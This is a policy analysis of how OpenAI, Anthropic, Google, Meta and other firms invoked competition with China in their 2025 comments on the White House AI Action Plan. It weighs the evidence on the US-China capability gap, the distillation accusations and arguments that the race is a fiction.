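# How frontier AI companies argued from competition with China in 2025

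## The 2025 request for comments and the companies that answered it

In February 2025 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president on science, asked the public what the new administration's plan for artificial intelligence should contain. More than 10,000 people and organisations replied, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, which together built or financed most of the leading American AI systems. In their filings, the companies asked for relief from state laws, freedom to train on copyrighted work, changes to chip export rules, and more electricity. Their requests differed, but they often justified them with the China-competition argument, the claim that the United States should adopt a policy because China will otherwise gain on it or overtake it in AI.

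### The request and the plan

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI safety. Three days later he replaced it with Executive Order 14179, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence" (Federal Register, 2025). The new order, a written instruction to federal agencies, made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Trump told officials to find and undo anything done under Biden's order that stood in the way of that policy, and he gave his advisers 180 days to submit an action plan.

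OSTP then asked the public for proposals. The National Science Foundation's *Request for Information* (2025), published on OSTP's behalf on 6 February, invited anyone to propose policy actions by 15 March. When a federal agency proposes a binding rule, it must generally publish a draft, take comments and respond to the significant ones. Here OSTP published no draft and promised only to consider the comments. Responses were voluntary, limited to one per respondent and 15 pages, and could not form the basis of a contract. Respondents also had to agree that the government might reuse their text without attribution. A company could therefore submit finished wording for the White House to adopt or ignore.

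The notice listed about twenty possible topics, from chips and data centres to intellectual property and export controls. China was not among them, and the executive order does not mention it either. Both texts refer to American dominance but name no rival. However, Axios' *How tech is weighing in on Trump 2.0's AI stance* reported in March that administration officials had made clear that beating China was a major priority. A company that built its filing around China was therefore addressing a concern it knew its readers had, though OSTP had not asked about it.

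Published counts of the replies differ. Mintz's *Trump Administration Receives 8,755 Comments for AI Action Plan* (2025), a law firm's newsletter, gives the March figure in its title. The IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, cited the Federal Register for a similar figure of more than 8,700 as of 18 March. In April the White House (2025) released "over 10,000" comments. NITRD, the federal coordination office that handled the replies, lists 10,068 after its staff removed duplicates and submissions that did not answer the request. NITRD's figure is the one to use. NITRD does not explain the gap, but the March count may have covered only comments made through the Federal Register's website, whereas OSTP also accepted replies by email and post.

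When the IAPP reviewed the comments in July, it found more than 9,000 from private citizens and about 755 from companies, nonprofits, universities, state and local governments and other organisations. Nearly all of the private citizens were worried about copyright infringement in the training of AI models. The large AI companies' filings were a very small part of the total.

The White House published its answer, *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), on 23 July. It opens with the statement that the United States "is in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. Its recommendations fall under three "pillars": innovation at home, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. The plan does not mention copyright. Unlike the request, it names China. One heading calls for countering Chinese influence in international governance bodies, and one recommendation is that the government test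 Chinese models for Communist Party talking points.

Like the request, the Action Plan has no legal force. The IAPP called it an advisory document and contrasted it with three executive orders that the White House released alongside it, on "woke AI" in government, data-centre permits and AI exports, which do bind federal agencies. The administration has nevertheless acted on much of the Plan. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) counted 103 recommendations and checked each against the public record as of 27 August 2026. It judged that the administration had completed a public output for seven, partly carried out 54 and begun work on nine more. It could not verify the remaining 33. Most of the evidence was guidance, solicitations and new programmes, with much less evidence of working infrastructure or finished deals.

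A match between a company's filing and the Action Plan is weak evidence that the filing influenced the Plan. The administration had its own aims before the first comment arrived, and several of the Plan's themes, such as the campaign against "woke AI", had interested few of the organisations that commented. Where a company asked for something officials already wanted, readers can't tell from the texts alone whether the company persuaded them or simply agreed with them.

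### DeepSeek's R1

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, the day of Trump's inauguration, while the White House was drafting its order. R1 became the main evidence for the companies that answered the request for comments. It is a reasoning model, a language model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers, which helps with mathematics and programming. It is also an open-weight model, which means that anyone can download its weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and run it.

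*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's own paper, describes the training in stages. An earlier version, R1-Zero, reasoned well, but its output was hard to read and mixed languages. The engineers therefore began R1's training with thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning. They then applied reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a problem and is trained to favor the kinds that score well. Next they selected good outputs and trained the model on them together with ordinary writing. A second round of reinforcement learning was meant to make the model more helpful and less harmful. This method uses a great deal of generated text, which is the important point for the policy argument.

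Investors reacted on 27 January, a week after the release, when shares in the chipmaker Nvidia fell 17% and the company lost roughly $600 billion in market value, as McKenna (2025) reported in *Nvidia sheds $600 billion in market cap*. DeepSeek had published results in which R1 matched or exceeded OpenAI's o1 model on several tests, and by its own account had developed the model in two months for under $6 million. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called it "AI's Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite of 1957. Dan Ives, an analyst at Wedbush Securities, disagreed and told investors to buy, since he thought DeepSeek could not replicate the infrastructure of the American technology giants. Trump called the release a wake-up call for American companies, according to Athrappully (2025). The one-day fall in share prices reflected investors' surprise and is little evidence of the model's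 quality, but that surprise mattered in Washington.

The companies wrote their filings less than two months later and used R1 to make different arguments. In OpenAI's filing, Lehane (2025), its vice president for global affairs, granted that R1's reasoning was "at best on par with several US models" and called the release noteworthy as "a gauge of the state of this competition". OpenAI thus treated R1 as a general sign that the race was close. Anthropic made a narrower argument. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, it pointed to the H20, a chip weak enough in other respects that Nvidia could legally sell it to China. The H20 is very good at generating text, which is a basic part of the reinforcement learning behind models like R1. Anthropic concluded that the chip rules had a gap and urged the government to act at once.

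### What the companies sell and what they asked for

Frontier AI companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, which are called frontier AI. OpenAI and Anthropic come closest to having no other business. OpenAI sells subscriptions to ChatGPT, which had more than 400 million users by the time OpenAI submitted its filing, and charges other firms to build on its models. Anthropic sells its Claude models, more to businesses and programmers than to the general public. In early 2025 both companies sold access to their leading models but kept the weights private.

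The other three are much larger and make most of their money from other businesses. Google earns most of its revenue from advertising, but it also develops the Gemini models, designs its own AI chips and rents out computing through its cloud business. Microsoft sells office software and cloud computing, and puts AI into both under the name Copilot. Meta earns nearly all its revenue from advertising on Facebook and Instagram, so it had less to lose from releasing its Llama models with open weights. Leach (2026) notes in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* that Microsoft also backs OpenAI, and that Google, together with Amazon, backs Anthropic.

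These differences explain much of what follows. A rule against releasing model weights would undermine Meta's strategy but not affect Anthropic's sales. Google and Microsoft rent computing to customers abroad, so limits on where advanced chips may go also limit where they can do business. Anthropic had no comparable foreign cloud business to protect when it asked for tighter chip controls. These commercial interests don't make a company's arguments wrong, but they are a reason to check the arguments on their own merits.

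Axios compared the filings of several large companies and trade groups and found a handful of common themes. One was preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. Another was fair use, the US copyright doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent. AI developers wanted it to cover the training of their models. A third was export controls, the rules that restrict the sale abroad of chips, chipmaking tools or model weights.

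OSTP had no power to grant several of the requests it collected. The executive branch writes export controls and can change them by itself, but the kind of preemption OpenAI wanted requires Congress, as Lehane acknowledged in a footnote. The courts largely decide questions of fair use. On open-weight models, the companies mostly needed the government not to act, and the White House wrote in the Action Plan that the choice to release a model is "fundamentally up to the developer".

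### What the companies had told Washington before

The companies had earlier approached the government differently. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that he supported a federal licensing scheme. The government would license AI models above a certain level of capability, require safety tests, and be able to withdraw a licence from a company that broke the rules. He also said that new laws should not stop innovation by smaller companies, researchers and open-source projects.

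That hearing was the first of six that the subcommittee held on the oversight of AI in 2023 and 2024. Leach reviewed about 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses and sorted the statements by theme. She calls one theme "AI nationalism", the belief that American companies promote the country's values and interests by building AI. Rijul Gupta, the head of the firm DeepMedia, warned senators against the "Chinese model approach" and contrasted it with a market-driven American tradition. William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, asked them to weigh security concerns against "preserving the U.S. lead in this technology area".

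Leach argues that industry laid out this way of thinking and senators then took it up, but her examples do not quite establish that order. Senator Chris Coons of Delaware raised concerns about AI that reinforces the values of the Chinese Communist Party at the first hearing, in May 2023, before Dally testified at the third and Gupta at the fifth. Leach also quotes representative passages rather than counting how often each theme came up. Her study is good evidence that appeals to American values and to the American lead were familiar in the Senate well before DeepSeek's release, but weaker evidence about who started them. It seems at least as likely that companies and senators encouraged each other.

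By July 2024 Altman had put the rivalry at the centre of his case. His *Washington Post* article "Who will control the future of AI?" described a choice between a democratic future for the technology, led by the United States and its allies, and an authoritarian one. He asked for better security at AI companies, large investments in data centres and power, a policy of "commercial diplomacy" that would include export controls, and new international institutions to set norms. Licensing companies like his own was no longer the main proposal. Eight months later Lehane offered the government cooperation on a "purely voluntary and optional basis" in exchange for relief from state laws. A federal licence could in principle be combined with preemption of state laws, since both would replace many authorities with a single national one, but OpenAI was no longer proposing that companies be compelled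 to take part.

By OpenAI's own account, most of the proposals in its 2025 filing predated DeepSeek's release of R1, which gave the company a new reason for policies it had largely settled on already. In January 2025, a week before that release and while Biden was still president, OpenAI had published a policy paper called the Economic Blueprint. Lehane restated three of its principles in the filing: free and fair competition, freedom for developers and users in exchange for following common-sense safety standards, and no government use of AI to amass power over citizens or to coerce other states. OpenAI (2025) described its proposals to the White House as either derived from the Blueprint or, in the case of copyright, an update to it.

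## How the companies built the argument from China

The companies usually made their arguments about China in the same three steps. They started from the premise that the United States has a small lead in AI and that China means to take it. They then linked the race to a particular policy, usually by saying that some rule or shortage burdens American firms and not Chinese ones. Finally, they asked the government to remove the burden. Lehane took all three steps on copyright within a page of OpenAI's filing. He argued that America's lead was "far from guaranteed", that Chinese developers would train on copyrighted work regardless of the law, and that the government should therefore protect American companies' freedom to train on it too.

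Each step needs its own evidence. Anyone can test the premise by comparing American and Chinese models over time. The link is harder to establish, because a company has to show that the rule slows American developers, that Chinese developers escape it, and that the difference is big enough to affect who leads. The size of the difference is easy to overlook, but American tax and pollution laws also apply to companies in Ohio and not in Shenzhen, and few people think this alone is a reason to repeal them. The company also has to show that its request is the right remedy. If Chinese firms ignore an American rule, the government could lift the rule for everyone, but it could also ban products that violate the rule from the American market.

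The argument can still be a good one. If the American lead is a few months, a rule that delays American developers by that long could erase it, but a company making this case has to estimate the delay. Lehane gave figures for some of OpenAI's requests, writing that federal security approval for an AI service takes 12 to 18 months, compared with one to three months under the commercial standard, and that a transmission line can take ten years or more. He gave no estimate of time or money for state laws or copyright.

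Anthropic (2025) used the same steps to argue for more regulation. Its main argument about China was that gaps in American rules helped Chinese developers, and it asked the government to tighten those rules. Companies can therefore use competition with China to argue for more regulation or less, depending on how they link it to regulation.

### OpenAI's list of China's advantages

On the fourth page of the filing, Lehane listed four "strategic advantages" of "CCP-controlled China" (CCP stands for Chinese Communist Party). The first is that China, as an authoritarian state, can quickly gather data, energy, talent and money. The second is the Belt and Road initiative, its programme of loans and construction abroad, which he expected China to use to coerce other countries into adopting its AI. The other two come from laws outside China. State AI laws in the US create "regulatory arbitrage",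 he wrote, and copyright rules in democratic countries create "copyright arbitrage".

Regulatory arbitrage normally means moving business to wherever the rules are loosest. In Lehane's account, no Chinese company moves or restructures anything. American companies bear a burden that Chinese companies do not. By calling this arbitrage and listing it beside Belt and Road, he presented a dispute about American law as part of Chinese power.

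His reasoning about state laws and copyright comes to eight premises.

1. America leads in AI, but its lead is small and shrinking. Partly supported. Lehane's evidence was DeepSeek's R1. One strong Chinese model can show that the gap is small, but he needed an earlier comparison as well to show that it was shrinking.
2. The Chinese Communist Party is determined to lead the world in AI by 2030. Only asserted, though he could easily have supported it, since China's State Council published a plan with that goal in 2017.
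3. American states are trying to pass industry-wide AI laws, some of them modelled on the European Union's. Partly supported. Two pages later Lehane cited a count of 781 AI-related bills introduced in the states in 2025. A bill can be AI-related without regulating the whole industry, however, and many bills never pass. He named none that followed the European model.
4. States can enforce these laws more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones. Only asserted, but plausible, since American companies have staff and assets within reach of state courts. Lehane did not claim that Chinese companies are exempt.
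5. Compliance could hinder American competitiveness and reduce the quality of training data. Only asserted, and hedged with "could" and "may". The one state bill he named anywhere in the filing was California's SB 1047, which the governor had vetoed in September 2024.
6. No American statute clearly protects AI training. Only asserted, but correct. The fair use section of the Copyright Act lists general factors for judges to weigh and does not mention AI.
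7. China is unlikely to respect foreign copyright in AI training, and its developers probably have all the same data already. Only asserted.
8. American labs are therefore at a disadvantage, while authors and artists gain little protection. This does not yet follow. If developers in both countries have the same data, neither side is ahead on data. American labs would fall behind only if a court or legislature took away access they already had.

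Lehane gave no source for any of the four advantages where he listed them. The filing has five footnotes, none about China, and four of them support statements about ChatGPT's users and what American parents and students think of AI. He did link to a Cisco security analysis for his claim that DeepSeek's models produce instructions for crime more readily. Letters to the government often have few references, and OSTP had set a 15-page limit, which OpenAI used in full. Even so, he documented American students' enthusiasm for AI better than the Chinese advantages on which his main requests depended.

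Lehane also made two claims about copyright that seem to conflict. On page 4, he listed the lack of clear statutory protection among China's advantages. On page 10, he credited the fair use doctrine for much of America's success in AI, including its many start-ups. Both claims can be true if current law favours AI companies and the danger comes from the lawsuits against them. He came close to saying this when he wrote that "the race for AI is effectively over" if Chinese developers can train on whatever they like and American ones lose the protection of fair use.

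Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan*, a column from March 2025, called it "absurd" to suggest that America would immediately lose to China if its companies had to pay for licences. The columnist disclosed that he co-hosts a podcast at *The New York Times*, which was suing OpenAI over copyright. His objection is still a good one, because Lehane compared free use with no use and left out paid use. Even so, the link Lehane drew between copyright and competition with China is stronger than the one about state laws. Training data goes directly into a model, and losing a large part of it could do more harm than extra paperwork. But that harm depended on cases that the courts had not yet decided.

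Lehane used China's other two advantages to argue for more government action. Because China can direct money and energy at AI, he wanted the United States to consider a sovereign wealth fund, tax credits, loans and purchase guarantees. He also proposed using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government give certain orders priority, to speed deliveries of turbines and transformers to data centres. He treated China's support for its companies as a reason for American support, and its disregard for American rules as a reason to have fewer of them. These positions are consistent, since a government can subsidise an industry and regulate it lightly. But when competition with China justifies whatever help or freedom from regulation a company wants, it is not much use for telling good policies from bad ones.

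### The filings side by side

OpenAI mentioned China throughout its filing, while Google hardly mentioned it. Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) uses the word "China" twice in 12 pages, both times in a paragraph about patents. Anthropic falls between the two. The counts below leave out web addresses, and "PRC" stands for the People's Republic of China.

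| | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Lehane | Google | Anthropic |
| Date | 13 March 2025 | 13 March 2025 | 6 March 2025 |
| Pages | 15 | 12 | 10 |
| Words for China | 36 (PRC 19, CCP 12, China 3, Chinese 2) | 2 (China 2) | 6 (China 4, Chinese 2) |
| Officials quoted | Trump and Vance | Trump and Vance | None |
| Uses of "safety" | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Main requests | Relief from state AI laws; fair use for training | More energy; preemption; looser export controls | Government testing of models; tighter export controls |

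A few of OpenAI's 36 words are adjacent, as in "CCP-controlled China", so the number of separate references is slightly lower. The difference between the companies was visible at the time. *How Tech and Civil Society Are Nudging Trump on AI Policy* (Lima-Strong, 2025) summarised the submissions of Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and several others, and mentioned China only under OpenAI.

Lehane mostly wrote "PRC" and "CCP", which name a state and a party, and contrasted them with "democratic AI", a phrase he used more than a dozen times. He defined it as AI shaped by the democratic principles "America has always stood for". In this account, the contest is between two political systems, and OpenAI's commercial success is a success for one of them. He also used "democratic" and "American" almost interchangeably, writing on one page that he wanted countries to build on "democratic rails" and on the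 next that he wanted AI built on "American rails". He did not discuss where a French company's model would belong, though it would presumably be democratic without being American.

Google shared his premise but did not name China. It wrote that America leads but that "our lead is not assured", and that policy will decide the outcome of a "global AI competition". Google used the same phrase in the blog post summarising its filing, again without naming China. It did not mention DeepSeek either. Much of its criticism of other countries was about regulation, and the place it named was the European Union, whose disclosure rules it considered too broad.

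Google applied the full three-step argument to China only in its paragraph on patents. It wanted to keep access to inter partes review, which lets a company ask the Patent and Trademark Office to reconsider a patent it has granted. Google reasoned that foreign companies, including Chinese ones, hold a growing share of American AI patents, that the office makes mistakes, and that foreign owners could use bad patents to block American developers. Unlike Lehane with his four advantages, Google cited sources, but they only loosely fit its claims. Its figure of more than 30% growth in a year covers all Chinese-held US patents, not just AI patents, and its error rate of nearly 40% comes from a 2013 study of software-related patents. Bad patents held by Americans would also get in Google's way, so its case for the review procedure barely depends on China.

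Meta's argument was about influence, specifically whose models other people build on, while Lehane's argument about state laws concerned the speed and cost of American development. According to Platformer, Meta wrote that export controls on open models would let "Chinese companies like DeepSeek" set the world's AI standard and spread authoritarian values with it. Restrictions on releasing weights need not slow Meta's researchers, but they would leave developers elsewhere with Chinese models to download. Meta was therefore claiming both that developers would switch to Chinese models and that whatever they built would carry those models' values, and each claim needs its own support.

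Meta was making the argument before R1 provided evidence for it. In March 2024, ten months before R1, Meta told the Commerce Department that making American technology the world's standard would "embed our innovation and values" in AI (Meta, 2024). R1 gave the company a specific competitor to name. Platformer criticized both OpenAI and Meta on this point. Meta has kept using the argument. According to Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026), Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in August 2026 that American developers face disadvantages against Chinese rivals, including in training data, and that policy should reduce those barriers.

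Anthropic argued for keeping advanced chips and AI models from China, and asked for neither preemption of state AI laws nor relief from copyright. Export controls deny adversaries the chips they would need to train powerful models, but a thief who copies a finished model's weights gets the benefit of those chips without having them. Anthropic wrote that the theft of even one leading model could significantly harm the system of controls, and it asked for tighter chip rules, intelligence sharing and stronger security at AI companies. Its argument about China is the most carefully connected in the three filings, because the request for stronger security follows from the request for chip controls.

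Its factual basis is thinner. Anthropic gave no source for its statement that existing controls had "effectively constrained" rival states, and five of the seven footnotes cite publications by Anthropic or its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Anthropic also relied less than OpenAI on the claim that the American lead was small. It based its case for urgency on a forecast that AI systems able to match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines could arrive as early as late 2026 or 2027. A reader who doubted that date would have had less reason to hurry, however close Chinese companies were.

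On energy, Anthropic returned to the usual argument that a shortage at home hurts American developers. It described the rivals as unnamed "authoritarian regimes" that court American companies with cheap power, and the articles it cited are about data centres in the Middle East. Its language about China became sharper later in the year. *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan*, published after the White House released the Plan, referred to the "Chinese Communist Party", a term Anthropic had not used in March.

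### Microsoft, Amazon and Andreessen Horowitz

Microsoft made its clearest argument about China in a blog post on the Diffusion Rule, the January 2025 rule that sorted countries into three tiers for access to advanced AI chips. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wrote that the rule would give China a strategic advantage in spreading its AI technology, as had happened with 5G mobile networks, according to Thurrott's *Microsoft Calls on U.S. to Ease AI Export Restrictions*. TechRadar's *Microsoft warns Trump against ‘strategic misstep’ in AI race* (2025) quoted the company's explanation that countries in the middle tier would look elsewhere for computing and the rule would become "a gift to China's rapidly expanding AI sector".

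Microsoft's filing itself was about other things. PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want*, an April 2025 summary, reported that the company asked for a modern electric grid, access to publicly funded data for training, worker education and laws against deepfake fraud. Microsoft also pointed to its investment of more than $50 billion in American AI infrastructure that year.

Amazon wanted faster approval of nuclear power projects and transmission lines, practical training for workers, more use of AI and cloud computing by federal agencies, and common international standards. PYMNTS reported that Amazon made the energy request to keep the United States competitive. Its summary of Amazon's filing does not mention China, though the summary is only a few bullet points and the filing itself may have. But Amazon used similar terms in July when it welcomed the finished Action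 Plan, calling energy and infrastructure the priority for maintaining "global leadership in AI".

Other respondents requested some of the same policies for reasons that do not depend on how close China is to the United States in AI. Uber and the bank JPMorgan Chase asked for federal preemption because of the patchwork of state AI laws, PYMNTS reported. The French company Mistral supported open models, arguing that they help research and security and let more people take part in developing AI. It also warned that too many restrictions on chips could push innovation into other countries.

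Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in start-ups, wrote on behalf of what it calls "Little Tech". In the firm's account of its filing, *a16z's Recommendations for the National AI Action Plan*, Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault (2025) described two sets of rivals, China and the large American technology companies. They argued that rules on how developers build models would hurt start-ups most, because some have no lawyer on staff. If start-ups can't compete, they wrote, America risks surrendering its lead, particularly to China. They therefore wanted the government to regulate harmful uses of AI but not the development of models, with the federal government in charge of the national market.

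They offered R1 as proof that a country which fails to put competitiveness first may let others catch up, but they named no American rule that had slowed anyone down. R1 shows that a Chinese company had come close to the American ones, but not why. In another passage, they treated China as an example to follow, suggesting that the United States support new jobs such as labelling data for AI, as the Chinese government had done to its companies' advantage.

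### Quoting Trump and Vance, and avoiding "safety"

OpenAI and Google both quoted Trump's order calling for the Action Plan and Vice President JD Vance's February 2025 speech at the AI Action Summit in Paris. Lehane put the order's statement of policy at the top of OpenAI's first page but dropped a word, so that "global AI dominance" became "global dominance". He also quoted Vance's promise that AI would make people "more productive, more prosperous, and more free". Google quoted Vance's call to "catch lightning in a bottle". None of these passages mentions China. The companies used them to show agreement with the administration's aims, and OpenAI then introduced China as the rival.

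Anthropic quoted no official, but it opened by endorsing the goal to "maintain and strengthen America's dominance", which is close to the wording of the order. It wanted to extend semiconductor controls, which it traced to Trump's first term. It also asked the White House to use an October 2024 national security memorandum on AI, without mentioning that Joe Biden had issued it. Google, by contrast, attributed the Diffusion Rule, which it disliked, to "the previous Administration". Each company described a policy's origin in the way most likely to get what it wanted from Trump's officials.

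In the same Paris speech, Vance said that the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". Platformer thought the companies had heeded him. It reported that the word "safety" appears once each in OpenAI's and Google's filings, not at all in Meta's, and in Anthropic's only in connection with the AI Safety Institute, the Commerce Department body that tests AI models. Platformer's count for Google is correct, but its count for OpenAI is too low. In OpenAI's filing, Lehane used the word three times, once in the institute's name and twice in one recommendation about international standards and regulation. Anthropic also used it three times, twice in the names of government institutes and once in the title of the *International AI Safety Report*.

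The corrected count supports Platformer's point almost as well as the original did. Of the seven uses in the three filings, only Google's refers directly to technical work on making AI safer, asking the government to help develop "safety benchmarks and mitigations". But the companies also discussed safety in other terms, which a count of one word leaves out. Google also asked the government to test whether advanced models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and Lehane proposed technical standards for protecting the country against such risks. Anthropic's first recommendation was about testing for the same kinds of danger, and it used "national security" more than twenty times in ten pages.

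## How narrow the American lead was, and whether speed could keep it

In OpenAI's filing, Lehane wrote that the American lead in AI was "not wide and is narrowing", and cited DeepSeek's R1 as evidence. Test scores from 2024 support him on both points. But the United States was far ahead in computing capacity, and later estimates put the best Chinese models about seven or eight months behind, with no clear sign that the gap was still closing.

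### Measuring the lead

In January 2024 the best American model's rating on Chatbot Arena was 9.3% above the best Chinese model's, and by February 2025 the difference was 1.7%. Chatbot Arena is a website where users put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. The votes determine each model's rating, as game results do in chess. These figures, the most quoted from early 2025, come from Stanford University's AI Index, an annual survey of the field. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025), a law article about the race with China, relies on them.

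A gap given as a percentage of a chess-style rating means little by itself, because the rating's zero point is arbitrary. Leading models were rated very roughly 1,150 to 1,400 in this period, so the gap shrank from a little over 100 points to a little over 20. By the standard formula for such ratings, users would have preferred the American model about 65% of the time at the start of 2024 and about 53% thirteen months later, with 50% being an even match.

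Scores on fixed tests converged too. Between the end of 2023 and the end of 2024, the American lead fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of subjects, and from 24.3 points to 1.6 on MATH, a set of competition math problems. Some of this narrowing is a ceiling effect. When the best models already answer about nine in ten questions correctly, a weaker model can score within a point or two of them and still do much worse on harder problems.

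Another way to measure the lead is to count the months Chinese developers take to match an American model. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. In October 2025, it had estimated an average lag of about three months for open-weight models from all countries, including American ones such as Meta's Llama.

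The US government has run its own tests through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute. In September 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones and found the American models ahead on most tests, with the largest gaps in software engineering and cybersecurity. In May 2026 it estimated that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI is part of an administration that wants to beat China, but its estimate is close to Epoch's.

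Lehane was therefore right that the lead was not wide. It had narrowed during 2024, but it did not clearly keep narrowing after that. Stanford's 2026 edition put the American lead in the Arena at 2.7% in March 2026, slightly larger than it had been a year earlier. All of these comparisons cover only models that outsiders can test, so they leave out unreleased models in both countries.

The gap in resources was much larger. Abiri cites estimates that the United States has about ten times China's AI computing capacity and attracted $109 billion in private AI investment in 2024, against China's $9.3 billion. The investment figures leave out state money, which matters more in China. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) notes that the state-owned Bank of China announced 1 trillion yuan (roughly $140 billion) for AI and robotics. Still, the tenfold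 advantage in computing had given American companies a lead of only months.

Adoption is the hardest to measure because it depends on what counts as use. Some of Trump's advisers preferred this measure. David Sacks, then the White House's chief adviser on AI, said winning meant a world that "runs on the American technology stack". By that standard, the United States could have the best model and still lose if most of the world's developers chose cheaper Chinese ones. A company that says America is "ahead" or "behind" should therefore specify the measure, since a policy that helps with one may not help with another.

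### China's stated goals

On the first page of OpenAI's filing, Lehane described a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". The date presumably comes from the State Council's 2017 plan. In the translation that Abiri quotes, the plan's targets for 2030 are for Chinese AI theory, technology and applications to reach world-leading levels and for China to become "the world's primary AI innovation center". Lehane's paraphrase is fair, since China can hardly be the primary centre while another country is well ahead of it.

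But he put it in a sentence about American companies approaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most capable people. Readers could easily conclude that China planned to reach AGI first, but its more recent plans give little support for that. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a 2026 article, found no reference to AGI or superintelligence in the AI+ Initiative, which it calls China's most comprehensive AI strategy. The initiative aims to spread AI to as many industries as possible, mainly to help the economy and cope with an ageing population. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 mentions the subject only to say that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". China's top economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity, technologies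 that mattered because nearly everyone came to use them.

Transformer also points out that Beijing has made no concerted effort to centralise the country's computing, which a state-led AGI programme would need. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Washington hasn't centralised American computing either. American companies are pursuing AGI with private money, and Chinese companies could do the same. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. But their companies have much less to spend than American ones. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, including its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI.

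Chinese researchers also disagree more than American ones about how to reach AGI. The dominant view in Silicon Valley is that larger models and more computing will lead to it. Zhu Songchun, who runs a Beijing institute devoted to general AI, doubts this and thinks a generally intelligent system must be able to act in the physical world. Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, agrees that such a system must be able to do so.

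China's published plans can't rule out secret ones. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) conclude that China does not obviously talk or behave as if it is trying to reach superintelligence first, "at any rate in public". Abiri likewise warns that Beijing's internal deliberations are opaque, so scholars have to infer its aims from public statements and rule changes.

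China can be interested in wide use of AI and still be competing. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo that AI was a strategic technology and urged officials to master advanced chips and basic software. The computer scientist Gao Wen wrote in the *People's Daily*, the party's newspaper, that AI was a "strategic commanding height for competition among major powers". The evidence best fits a government that wants to lead in AI as an industry and a source of national power but hasn't committed to building AGI as fast as possible.

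### The distillation accusations

American companies also said Chinese models had improved so quickly because their developers had copied American ones. The alleged method is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Companies often do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use outputs to build competing models, so a rival that wants to distil their models on a large scale has to hide it.

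OpenAI told the *Financial Times* in January 2025 that it had seen evidence of distillation by DeepSeek, but did not publish it. DeepSeek responded in the version of its R1 paper published in *Nature* that September, saying that it had not deliberately trained on OpenAI's outputs, though the web pages used to train the underlying model contained text generated by OpenAI's models. Both accounts could be partly true, since text from ChatGPT was common on the web by then.

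Anthropic gave more detail in February 2026, when it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It said it had identified the companies from IP addresses, account data and information from other firms. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of the exchanges and Moonshot for 3.4 million. DeepSeek, whose model had caused the alarm in Washington, accounted for about 150,000, or less than 1%.

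These figures are specific enough to take seriously, but only Anthropic has the logs, and it competes with the companies it accused. The figures also don't show how much the exchanges improved the Chinese models. An exchange could be a hard programming problem with a full solution, which is valuable training material, or a one-line answer.

If distillation did help Chinese developers a great deal, the case for racing is weaker in one respect, because releasing better American models faster also gives them better models to copy. The obvious remedies are to verify customers' identities and monitor for suspicious use, neither of which requires the government to relax any rule on American companies.

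### Ó hÉigeartaigh's case that the race is a fiction

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk and governance at the University of Cambridge, argues that the companies' premise about China's intentions is wrong. In his May 2025 paper *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, he wrote that the story of a US–China race for global dominance through AI "began as, and in significant regards remains to date, a fiction".

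Ó hÉigeartaigh reasons that nobody can race alone, and that the stronger versions of the race story, in which the winner gains lasting dominance, come almost entirely from the West. They do not match how Chinese officials and companies describe their own aims. The race to AGI is mostly between companies based in the United States. He made this last point in the title of his article, *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*.

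Many of the story's prominent proponents stand to gain investment, lighter regulation or greater influence from it, and he thinks some of them use the threat of Chinese dominance to push recommendations that help them directly. In the Transformer article, one of his co-authors gives an example from 2017, when Sam Altman reportedly told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". Rendall and colleagues see a resemblance to earlier cases in which groups that had privileged information and an interest in competitive policies exaggerated a foreign threat.

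Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the fiction dangerous because it could come true. If American leaders act as though they are in a race for permanent dominance, Chinese leaders may decide they have to enter it, and developers in both countries will be tempted to cut corners on safety. He also worries that some officials will take superintelligence seriously while others dismiss it. He asks whether nuclear deterrence would have worked if decision makers had disagreed vastly about what the bombs could do.

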